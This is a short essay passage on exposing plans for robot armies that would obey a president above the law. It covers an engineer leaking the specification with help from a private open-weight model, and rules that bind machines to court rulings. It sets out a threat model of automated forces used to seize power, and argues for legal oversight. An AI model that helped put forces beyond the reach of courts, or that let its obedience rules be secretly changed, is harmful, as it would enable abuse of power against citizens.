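The most useful evidence to expose may also appear early, in contracts and technical documents. If a ministry asks for robots that put the president's orders above the law, one engineer can publish the specification while people will still carry out the decisions of judges and members of parliament. An open-weight model could help the engineer find the relevant page in private.

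But early evidence is easier to ignore, as happened with the report on Peru's forged signatures. Few people would be shocked by a clause about which orders a robot should follow. The engineer may lose their career over a danger that most people consider remote.

Exposure could still be effective after automation if the machines have to obey the courts and nobody can secretly change that rule. A journalist could then convince a judge to stop an entire robot force with one ruling. That would be an improvement on many human armies, whose soldiers have often carried out illegal orders. But supporters of the rule have to get it adopted before the army buys the machines.
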